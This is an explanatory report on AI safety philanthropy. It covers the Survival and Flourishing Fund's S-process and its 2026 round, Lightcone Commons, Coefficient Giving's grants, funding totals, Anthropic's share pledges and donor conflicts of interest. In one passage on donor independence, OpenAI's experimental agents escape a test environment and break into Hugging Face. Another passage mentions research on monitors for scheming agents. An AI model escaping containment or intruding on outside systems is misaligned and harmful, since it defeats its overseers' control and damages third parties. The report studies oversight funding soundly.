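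Evaluators can't gain influence by exaggerating all their scores. If Ana multiplied every score by ten, neither Ana's order of preference nor the result would change. But Ana could gain by falsely scoring the laboratory at zero. Ben would then direct the fifth $100,000 to it, and all of Ana's money would go to the benchmark project. By Ana's true scores, this outcome is worth 28, compared with 26 if Ana scored honestly.

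Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who has been an SFF evaluator several times, acknowledges in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that evaluators can game the system to some extent, but thinks they can't do so without making it obvious. In the example, Ben and the funder could ask why Ana had praised a laboratory in discussion but given it nothing.

Another weakness is that SFF's software only accepts curves that never rise. A new organisation that needs $300,000 to hire a team may be unable to do anything useful with only $100,000. In *Resource allocation when projects have ranges of increasing returns*, Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2008) found that when each extra dollar given to a project is at first worth more than the last, a small enough budget should all go to one project. The S-process may instead give several new organisations too little to start, unless the evaluators or the funder notice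 and correct the amounts.

The curves are useful for deciding what to fund next. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, SFF reran the simulation with an extra $5 million to show other donors where more money would go.

### Speculation Grants

A full S-process round takes six to eight months, so SFF also lets about 40 people, called Speculators, make grants at any time. Each has a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Most organisations receive the money within a month of a Speculator's approval.

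A Speculation Grant works partly as an advance, which SFF deducts from the amount the round later recommends. In 2025, for example, METR, which evaluates AI models, got $120,000 from a Speculator, and the round later recommended $548,000. If the round recommends less than the advance, the organisation keeps the advance and gets nothing more.

A Speculation Grant also guarantees an applicant a place in the next round. Evaluators can add other applicants but rarely do. More than 95 per cent of the applications SFF assessed in past rounds had a Speculation Grant, so an applicant usually has to convince one speculator before the evaluators consider the proposal.

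### What went wrong in SFF's 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* gave a deadline of 22 April for the main round and a results date of September, and SFF published the results on 30 September. It had expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million but recommended $63 million. The Freedom Track's evaluators directed $31 million, although SFF had planned $2 million to $4 million for that track. Applicants could hardly have predicted what they would get, because the funders decide the total and the weight of each evaluator only at the end.

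*SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), an essay by an evaluator, argues that five months is too long for organisations that need money to start or grow. SFF had told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but the job took much longer. The essay's author read no application in full, and other evaluators often relied on AI summaries. Some evaluators also drew curves that didn't match their views. One evaluator's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the evaluator changed them after the author objected.

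Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs SFF's rounds, disputed some of this, replying that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200 proposals and that Speculators had approved more than $8 million in April and May for organisations that couldn't wait. But 50 proposals in 30 hours leaves only 36 minutes for each, even if none of that time goes to meetings. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) had already reported working well beyond the required hours in both 2024 and 2025 and still having no time to investigate every promising application seriously.

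A separate dispute concerned who could block a grant. SFC may decline to handle a grant that it thinks would do more harm than good. In 2026 it asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposals, and initially told evaluators that this panel could approve or veto them. SFC says in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) that the panel was only ever advisory. It blames the error on internal confusion, for which its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, takes responsibility.

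Four members of the panel have agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. All but the Center for Human-Compatible AI had received recommendations in SFF's 2025 round. SFC told evaluators how many members supported or opposed a proposal, but only its staff and the funders know how each member responded, so a rejected applicant can't tell whether an organisation that competes for the same money opposed its proposal.

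Even without a panel veto, one enthusiastic evaluator is not always enough to secure a grant, because SFC can refuse applications itself. Ashkie said on 9 September that the process had caused "confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". SFC also declined to handle some applications that evaluators had recommended. According to Manifund's bulletin, SFC does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to support work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

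A published SFF recommendation does not guarantee payment. On 3 October SFF withdrew its recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth, saying that after announcing the results it had learned of public statements by him that it found objectionable and contrary to its values. Wentworth had already received a Speculation Grant, but the funders would not pay the rest.

Most of these problems come from how SFF runs the S-process rather than from the algorithm. The essay's guess is still that SFF's grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget, and it credits the S-process with not handing a donor's power to a permanent foundation.

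### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026 Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion website LessWrong, launched Lightcone Commons, a new version of the S-process. Lightcone Infrastructure had previously helped develop SFF's software. Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join Lightcone Commons as a funder. Funders can follow its evaluators, bring their own or choose projects directly.

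Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one has $3 million to give and another has $1 million, and both want a project to get $100,000, they pay $75,000 and $25,000 respectively. If only the smaller funder thinks the project should get $150,000, that funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

Applicants answer four main questions and don't need a Speculation Grant to enter a round. Evaluators can skip meetings and stick to subjects they know. Nobody on the platform can block another funder's grant, though Lightcone may refuse to handle the payment. For urgent cases, funders can give budgets to "direct grantors", who make grants immediately. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 the project wins in the next round goes back into that grantor's budget.

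Funders pay a fee on top of each grant, equal to 2 per cent of the grant for the evaluators and 3 per cent for Lightcone. On a $1 million grant, the evaluators earn $20,000. Their share helps to attract capable people, but it rewards them for persuading funders rather than for choosing projects that succeed.

Lightcone expected to announce its first recommendations by about 23 October, two months after applications closed. It had published no results by 1 November, but Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* has since reported the first round's grants. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, hopes to hold monthly rounds from early 2027 and cut the average wait to two or three weeks.

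### A $160 million grant and a $7,000 grant

Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant, of $160 million, to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK institute. Resolution uses AI to speed up alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

The base grant is $108 million. The other $52 million, about a third of the total, depends on successful hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. The base grant includes a small regranting budget, which Resolution plans to spend on outside researchers and on shared services it relies on. Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now, but Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources once it has results.

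BlueDot, by contrast, had made 1,276 grants worth a total of $9.15 million by November 2026, or about $7,200 each. Resolution's grant is about 22,000 times as large but took six weeks, only about eight times the average wait for a Rapid Grant. BlueDot can decide quickly and accept some failures because it loses little when a $7,200 grant fails and may learn something about the recipient.

Coefficient Giving could not treat $160 million in the same way. Irving's long public record gave it evidence that few first-time applicants could offer, and the conditions limit its potential loss if Resolution fails to recruit. Even with those conditions, $108 million depends on a judgement that took six weeks. A small grant would have been little use to Resolution, though, because $7,200 might buy one person some time or computing power but could not support a team.

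### What the terms of a grant do to hiring

An organisation can spend a general support grant however it chooses, while a project grant pays for specified work. Nearly all of SFF's 2025 recommendations were for general support, although some were for a single team within a larger organisation. AI Forge, a programme run by two US government research agencies, funds specific university research, with awards of about $1.5 million over one year.

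Project grants make it easier for a funder to see what it has paid for. They suit universities, which already have buildings and administrators, and researchers who want to test one idea. A small independent organisation must also find money for rent, accounts and management. The Foresight Institute's 2026 call for AI projects capped such overheads at 10 per cent. Project money is also hard to use for a general pay rise or to keep a good researcher between projects.

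The length of a grant also affects how soon an organisation must reapply and how long it can guarantee staff pay. If an organisation has money for one year and the next funding round takes six to eight months, it has to apply within the first four to six months to avoid a gap in funding. By then it may have little to show. A researcher who joins six months into a one-year grant has only six months of guaranteed pay, compared with two and a half years under a three-year grant.

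Some funders now make longer commitments. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on AI control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity. In 2025, Coefficient Giving awarded BlueDot $25.6 million in general support over three years, and BlueDot grew from 6 to 20 staff in six months of 2026. These grants were also very large, so the organisations' growth doesn't show how much the longer commitments helped.

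Having several funders can also make jobs more secure, because an organisation is less likely to lose all its income at once. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists competitive, long-term positions among the benefits of FAR.AI's funding commitments. But some commitments depend on other donors. Of the $919,000 that SFF recommended for FAR.AI in 2025, $719,000 was a matching pledge, which FAR.AI could claim only by raising money elsewhere. Such pledges encourage an organisation to find more donors, but it can't safely promise salaries from the money until those donors have paid.

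A funder that makes a long commitment can't easily move the money if the research fails or a better project appears. Coefficient Giving reduced this risk in its grant to Resolution by making part of the money conditional. Resolution can offer jobs now using the base amount, and Coefficient Giving can hold back the conditional part.

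## How much private money there is and how concentrated it is

In 2014 nearly all AI safety research took place at two organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which together spent $1.75 million that year. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put spending across the field at $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some programme on AI safety.

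Some of the early growth came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that awarded a round of research grants in 2015 after Elon Musk gave it $10 million. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, started funding AI safety the same year. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that few other philanthropists were interested then.

Growth was uneven after that. The Future Fund, funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, promised about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November. Some organisations never received their grants and others had to pay money back, which still worries nonprofits, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*.

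*Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis of Open Philanthropy's grants database, predicted $105 million of AI grants for 2025 by extending the past trend in a straight line. Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, more than three times the prediction. It is on course for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures cover technical safety research, security and field-building (training people and creating organisations).

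### The main funders

Manifund's bulletin, last updated on 1 November 2026, lists 13 funders. Besides well-established funders, the list includes the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which pools donations for urgent projects. The table gives their grants in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
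|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 (estimate) | Manifund's guess from the foundation's announcements |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 (estimate) | A target in hiring materials that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Its upper limit for all causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | 100 | Its own target |
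| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 | Recommendations in its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AISTOF | 15 (estimate) | 40 (estimate) | Private communication with Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 (estimate) | Manifund's guess, as Schmidt published no total |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 (estimate) | Mostly Manifund's projections |
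| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

The four smaller funders are BlueDot Impact, Manifund itself, the Transformative AI Fund and the GTR AI Safety Fund. The GTR AI Safety Fund distributes money from Jan Beckers, a German technology investor who has committed €50 million over three to seven years.

The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is one of the least certain figures. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by 1 November it had not published a list of them. Its resilience programme also covers defences against biological and cyber attacks, and the effects of AI on young people, so only part of the money will pay for technical AI safety research.

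Other rows are broad too. Macroscopic also funds animal welfare, and Astralis concentrates on international cooperation and building expertise in Europe and Asia. The $1.85 billion total is therefore an upper-end figure for AI safety, broadly defined. Nobody has published a reliable figure for technical research alone.

The estimate in Longview's row depends heavily on one assumption. In July, Manifund noticed that the cumulative total on Longview's website had risen from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. Manifund doubled that increase to get about $350 million for the year. It later switched to the $200 million target, but Longview now says only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger" than 2025.

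### Why the totals disagree

Coefficient Giving's 2025 total could be any of three figures:

- **$324 million** is the value of the 189 grants that its public database lists under its fund for AI.
- **$351 million** is Coefficient's own total for technical safety, security and field-building.
- **$409 million** adds to the first figure another $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general.

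The table uses the highest total. This probably includes some grants that have little to do with AI, but the public database leaves out some that do. For 2026, the database lists only $287 million across the two funds, less than Coefficient says it committed in August. The missing grants include $160 million for Resolution and more than $70 million for Redwood Research. Coefficient also adds or reclassifies grants long after making them, so the total for a past year can change.

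Coefficient's 2026 total measures commitments rather than payments, so it includes the full value of the two-year Redwood grant and of a three-year, $68 million grant to Epoch AI. Together these grants add $138 million to the total, but the two organisations will receive an average of about $58 million a year while both grants last. AI Impacts counted money in the year the work took place, so its early totals are not strictly comparable with today's. Those early totals also included a few company researchers, at an assumed cost of $300,000 each.

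Funders sometimes announce money long before they pay it, or never pay it. By late September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. The Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund found little sign of the money, and the fund's website no longer mentions it.

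Regranted money can be counted twice. Coefficient gives money to BlueDot, which gives it to individuals, and AISTOF made $2.77 million of its grants through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026. That is a large amount relative to the $7.05 million Manifund moved in that time. But even if all the money from BlueDot and Manifund were double-counted, removing it would lower the field's 2026 total by only 1 per cent.

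Some support is in kind. In October, Nvidia committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Manifund sensibly leaves it out of the table, because Nvidia's price for its own product is a poor guide to what researchers would have paid.

Manifund also runs a database called Trace, which covers a longer period. In August 2026, *Announcing Trace* gave a total of $2.8 billion in AI safety funding across more than 4,500 grants. By November the total had reached $3.5 billion, partly because coverage had improved. Manifund uses AI to sort most grants by cause and guesses the totals of funders that don't report them. Individual grants make up only 9 per cent of the money recorded for AISTOF.

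### How much comes from one funder

Dividing Coefficient's row by the total gives a share of 72 per cent in 2025 and 54 per cent in 2026. The share falls even though Coefficient's giving more than doubles, because the other funders' combined giving rises from $157 million to $852 million. Different assumptions give somewhat different shares:

| Year and assumption | Coefficient's share |
|---|---|
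| 2025, as listed | 72% |
| 2025, using Coefficient's own $351 million | 69% |
| 2025, using the $324 million from its AI fund | 67% |
| 2026, as listed | 54% |
| 2026, with Longview at $350 million | 50% |
| 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation | 62% |

Coefficient therefore supplies at least half of the listed money under each of these assumptions. The fall in its share between the two years is less certain, because more than a third of the other funders' apparent growth comes from grants the OpenAI Foundation has not published. Astralis was already making grants in 2025 but has no figure for that year, so the 2025 shares are slightly too high.

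Different funders also draw on the same donors. Coefficient gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple whose wealth comes from Facebook, which Moskovitz co-founded. In 2026 Moskovitz also provided $29.03 million of the $63.13 million in SFF's main round. Jaan Tallinn, previously SFF's only funder, provided the other $34.10 million, almost exactly what SFF recommended in 2025. Nearly all of SFF's growth in 2026 came from Moskovitz, who was already the field's dominant donor.

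Moskovitz planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons as well. If all of Coefficient's $1 billion comes from the couple, these contributions bring their total to about $1,034 million, or 56 per cent of the money expected in 2026. The Lightcone figure dates from July, when the round was much smaller, but even if Moskovitz had paid for the entire $45 million round, the couple's share would be only 58 per cent. Tallinn's SFF money and the $10 million he planned for Lightcone come to 2.4 per cent.

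How concentrated the funding appears depends on whether one counts donors or decision-makers. SFF's evaluators and Coefficient's staff may disagree about a project, so an applicant whom Coefficient rejects can still get Moskovitz's money through SFF. But if Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, stopped giving, both sources would shrink at once.

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, provided "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy. Many of its leading grantees want to get less than half of their income from any one source. While one source supplies more than half of the total, they can all do this only if some other organisations rely on that source even more heavily. When one organisation raises more from other funders, it leaves less of that money for the rest.

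### Compared with company spending

No reliable total exists for what AI companies spend on safety research. A rough calculation from team sizes and salaries puts annual spending around 2023 at $32 million for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the much smaller Conjecture combined, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. It assumed that each company had between 5 and 40 safety researchers, each costing $300,000 to $600,000 including overheads.

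Those companies have since grown enormously, so the figure is a poor guide to 2026. At $600,000 a person, they would need about 3,000 safety researchers in total to match the $1.85 billion that philanthropists expect to give. They could also spend that much with far fewer researchers if those researchers used a lot of computing power. It is therefore unclear whether companies or philanthropists now spend more on safety research.

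Philanthropic funding for AI safety is far smaller than spending on AI development. Berger and Oehlsen put capital spending on AI data centres at more than $200 billion in 2024, nearly ten times the 2015 level. Donors probably gave well under $1 billion to AI safety that year. Coefficient estimated that donors spent about 20 times as much on climate change, or $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. On those figures, companies spent roughly 270 to 440 times as much on data centres as donors gave to AI safety.

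Even the lower end of that estimate looks high compared with Coefficient's own $168 million. If Coefficient really was the dominant donor in 2024, the estimate must include kinds of work that Coefficient's figure leaves out. A narrower definition would make the gap with data-centre spending even larger.

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. This is 44 times the year's expected philanthropic giving to AI safety. Anthropic will spend the money over several years and some of it may go to safety research, but most of its rivals are raising and spending large sums too.

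### Money from Anthropic's founders and staff

Until recently, the growth of AI had brought few new large donors into the field. Manifund observed in July that every major funder except the OpenAI Foundation had been there for a long time. Anthropic's share sale could change this, because the company, its founders and its staff have promised to give away stock.

Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, or 5 per cent of its stock, into a Public Benefit Fund. The stake was worth about $74 billion on 23 November, when the shares closed at $87.64. Anthropic may add another 2 per cent each time its value rises by half, but it has not said when the fund will start paying out. Technical AI safety may get little of the money. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* describes a broad aim of increasing AI's benefits for humanity, and the first commitment was $200 million to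 study AI's effects on workers.

About half of Anthropic's staff have joined its donation scheme. The company matches donated shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. The news site TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion in stock and that the company would add $53 billion, at a share price of about $95. Most staff cannot sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Many may then use donor-advised funds, accounts that let people take a tax deduction immediately and choose charities later. These accounts have no minimum annual payout, so the money could stay in them for years.

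Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged 80 per cent of their own shares. Transformer valued the pledge at $37.8 billion in March. The figure was nearly $80 billion by October (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*) and $112 billion at November's initial share price. The pledged fraction did not grow. The rise came from Anthropic's valuation, and a fall in the share price would reduce the pledge's value just as quickly. Anthropic's filing to investors describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders must wait up to a year before they can sell all their shares.

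None of these promises specifies how much will go to AI safety. If a tenth of the $76 billion in staff pledges and company matching went to it in equal amounts over ten years, that would be $760 million a year, more than all the giving listed for 2025. A hundredth would be $76 million a year, a little more than Longview directed to AI safety in 2025. UA.News reports that TechCrunch's interviews suggested that the money might go to AI safety research and groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each dollar. But effective altruists also give heavily to global health and animal welfare.

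The record of other wealthy donors gives some reason for caution about how much Anthropic's founders will give, and how soon. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". David Callahan, editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy, though he expected Anthropic's founders to honour their pledges eventually.

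More donors might not make funding decisions more independent. New donors with little time may ask Coefficient or Longview where to give. Coefficient's staff would then choose much of the research that gets funded, even if Moskovitz and Tuna supplied a smaller share of the money. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient, raises this concern. It also names Astralis as a likely adviser, but Astralis refuses money from employees of major AI companies.

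Coefficient is helping its grantees grow, partly to prepare them for this money. It also says that staff time is the main limit on its own work, so new donors who rely on its advice could have to wait for the same few grantmakers.

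## Whether the source of the money compromises independence

A donor can influence research without asking anyone to change a result. Researchers may avoid a subject because they expect the donor to refuse to fund it, or soften their criticism of a company whose shares fund their grants. A government may hesitate to criticise a company that has just given government laboratories computing power. Outsiders can rarely observe such pressure, so most of the evidence concerns incentives and the rules meant to limit them.

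### When a donor stops paying

FTX's bankruptcy in November 2022 showed how suddenly a large donor can disappear. The exchange's Future Fund had supported intermediaries as well as researchers. Longview had received $17.9 million from it, according to The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited grantees who had lost money to apply to it. That gave them a chance to continue but made them more dependent on the field's largest donor.

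Donors also leave by choice. In 2024 Good Ventures, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, stopped funding several smaller fields, including research on whether digital minds could have interests that matter morally. Grantees in those fields had to look for other funders, regardless of the quality of their work. For research on digital minds, possible funders included Macroscopic, which lists AI welfare among its priorities according to Manifund, and Longview, which has run a private fund for digital minds, though the fund no longer has a working web page.

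The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave small grants to individuals and new projects, wound down more gradually. It made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, worth $5 million to $6 million in total. In 2025 it made only 20, worth $1.2 million, and in August 2026 it closed. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects. BlueDot now makes far more small grants than the fund ever did. At least $25.6 million of the $71 million BlueDot has raised came from Coefficient, which means that much of its money comes from the same couple.

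The field could probably survive the loss of its largest donors. Moskovitz and Tuna supply just over half the money expected in 2026. Without them, the total would still be about $820 million, more than all the listed funders gave in 2025. But nearly a third of that $820 million is a guess at what the OpenAI Foundation will give, and some organisations depend heavily on Moskovitz and Tuna. Resolution has no other funder, so if they withdrew, it would have to persuade a new donor to take over a $160 million commitment.

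A donor who keeps giving can shape the agenda by announcing what it will pay for. In September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders of new AI safety organisations anything from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Coefficient publishes a list of the initiatives it wants and automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Jaan Tallinn's published priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) include speed limits on AI development, off-switches and certification of data centres. Both donors are open about their preferences, but a researcher with a different view of what makes AI dangerous has fewer places to apply. SFF also withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth over his statements, which may make researchers more careful about what they say in public.

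Written rules can limit a donor's control, but usually only partly. The *Fundraising Policy* of Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) bars donors from dictating research topics but lets them restrict a gift to an area of research. Such a rule protects a researcher's conclusions better than it protects the choice of subject.

### Donors with a stake in AI companies

The OpenAI Foundation owns a stake in OpenAI, so it has less to give away when OpenAI's value falls. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the foundation's AI resilience programme, which covers the safety of AI models. If a grantee discovered a danger that led to costly restrictions on OpenAI, the foundation would lose money. It might fund such research anyway, but by November it had still not published its resilience grants, so outsiders could not check whether it funded OpenAI's critics.

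Open Philanthropy's link to OpenAI was a $30 million gift that Tuna and Moskovitz made through their foundation in 2017, when, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, OpenAI was a little-known nonprofit laboratory. Neither the couple nor their foundation owns any of OpenAI, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, so they have no investment there to protect. They might still be embarrassed if the company they helped turned out to be dangerous.

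Coefficient has nonetheless funded people who investigate OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in researchers from Redwood Research and METR to find out what had happened. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Coefficient had awarded Redwood the $36m grant in November 2025. The donor's old gift evidently did not prevent the investigation, but OpenAI chose the investigators and decided to let them in.

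Moskovitz also bought shares in Anthropic when it raised $124 million in 2021. Tallinn led that round, and the other investors included Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic. Several of the field's main donors therefore had an early financial interest in Anthropic, though some may have sold their shares since. In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna told Forbes that they wanted to return any large gain to philanthropy and dispel the impression of a conflict of interest.

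Forbes put the stake at $500 million in November 2025, or about 0.13 per cent of Anthropic's $380 billion valuation three months later. Forbes later gave an upper limit of 0.8 per cent, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. At Anthropic's share price in late November 2026, those percentages would be worth roughly $2 billion and $12 billion. In 2025 Forbes estimated Moskovitz's personal fortune and the foundation's assets at about $21 billion together, so the stake could equal anywhere from about a tenth of that sum to more than half of it.

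In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged that Anthropic's rising value enriches Good Ventures and Coefficient, that this money ends up supporting METR, and that METR's favourable reviews help Anthropic. The post drew nearly 5 million views, and Protos reported the allegation without checking whether it was true. Moskovitz replied that all the Anthropic shares were in the couple's foundation and brought them no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, said that the shares had not gone to Coefficient itself.

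If those replies are right, nobody on the donors' side profits personally. The foundation would still have more to give away if Anthropic's share price rose, so a smaller conflict remains. Bass traces only a possible route for the money, and showing that the money changed METR's findings would require evidence from the reviews themselves.

Personal ties may matter more than the shares. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president. Wikipedia's *Coefficient Giving* lists Karnofsky as one of five members of Coefficient's board. The seat gives an Anthropic employee a formal role in the decisions of the field's largest donor, including those that affect Anthropic unless he recuses himself. Smith (2026) asked Berger about the impression these ties create in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy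 boom*, and Berger answered that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and had no personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Anthropic's staff as donors

Anthropic's safety policy, updated in February 2026, requires that outside bodies reviewing its safety claims have no financial interest in the company. But Transformer reports that Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, has pointed out that many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer with no Anthropic shares can therefore still rely on donations from people with large holdings in the company.

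Those donors could have an effect without interfering, by preferring organisations whose ideas fit with Anthropic's continued growth. According to Transformer, it is reasonable to expect that little of the money will reach PauseAI, Evitable or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nobody can test this prediction until Anthropic's staff are free to give away most of their shares.

Anthropic will also control its Public Benefit Fund, because the fund is a wholly owned company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reports that Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. The fund may still support nonprofits. If these included organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models, they could depend on the company almost as directly as a contractor does.

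TNW raises a different problem with money from AI shares. If those shares fell sharply, donors would have less to spend on examining AI companies, possibly just when the companies most needed watching. This applies more to future donations than to past ones, because most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has directed came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. Facebook's owner, Meta, also develops AI, but the fortune did not come from AI. New donors could reduce this risk by selling some shares early and investing the proceeds elsewhere.

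### The companies' AI Safety Fund

AI companies have also paid for outside research through a shared pool, the AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. Its backers were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations. The Meridian Institute ran the fund at first, which put another organisation between the companies and the grants. Since Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, has managed the money directly (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund*).

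Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients in December 2025, chosen from more than 100 proposals. The recipients had received a total of over $5 million. Apollo Research, for example, was building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio was testing whether agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm.

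These grants averaged about $460,000, too little to give the companies much power over the larger recipients. For FAR.AI, one of the recipients, an average grant would equal about 1.5 per cent of the money that funders committed to it in 2025. The companies had more influence over the research subjects. The calls for proposals covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents, all of which a developer might want to study anyway.

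The Forum says it will spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. Manifund found no new grantees in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down. Closing the fund would remove a possible source of bias, but it would also end one of the few arrangements in which rival developers shared the cost of independent research.

### Rules for evaluators and funders

METR refuses payment from AI companies, which is the simplest way for an organisation that judges them to protect its independence. It can afford to refuse because of philanthropy, and it announced $71 million in new commitments in six months of 2026. According to Protos, the companies still give METR a substantial amount of free model use. METR has to use the models to test them, but free use is worth money and a company can withdraw it.

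In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators doing this work should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. Its fees may matter little to a firm of Accenture's size, but Accenture still has a commercial reason to keep its client happy. A levy on all developers would remove that incentive, provided that someone other than the developers hired the evaluators.

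Social ties can compromise independence as well as money. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some company staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw if similar rules applied to it. That would be a serious loss in a field this small, because the people best able to judge a model have often worked or trained with those who built it.

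Gyges adds that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. Independent funding would not fix the second weakness, because METR could still lose access after an unwelcome report unless a law required Anthropic to let it in.

Astralis has some of the strictest donor rules of any funder. It pools money from well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. It therefore can't accept any of the coming wave of donations from Anthropic's staff. Even so, by August 2026 it had mobilised more than $60 million that year, which suggests that a funder can keep such rules and still mobilise large sums, at least while other rich donors are interested.

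Coefficient Giving adopted a narrower rule in October 2026. It sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity, and will now immediately donate any resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets. It expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) says the purpose is to keep Coefficient's work on AI policy "credibly independent". If new regulations made one of these companies more valuable, the charity would gain instead of Coefficient.

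The charity doesn't judge AI companies, so its new interest in them should do little harm. But the rule is a default, and as worded it covers only Coefficient's investments from now on, which excludes Moskovitz's 2021 purchase of Anthropic shares. Even if Coefficient owns no shares in a company it has backed, it may also want that company to succeed for the sake of its own reputation.

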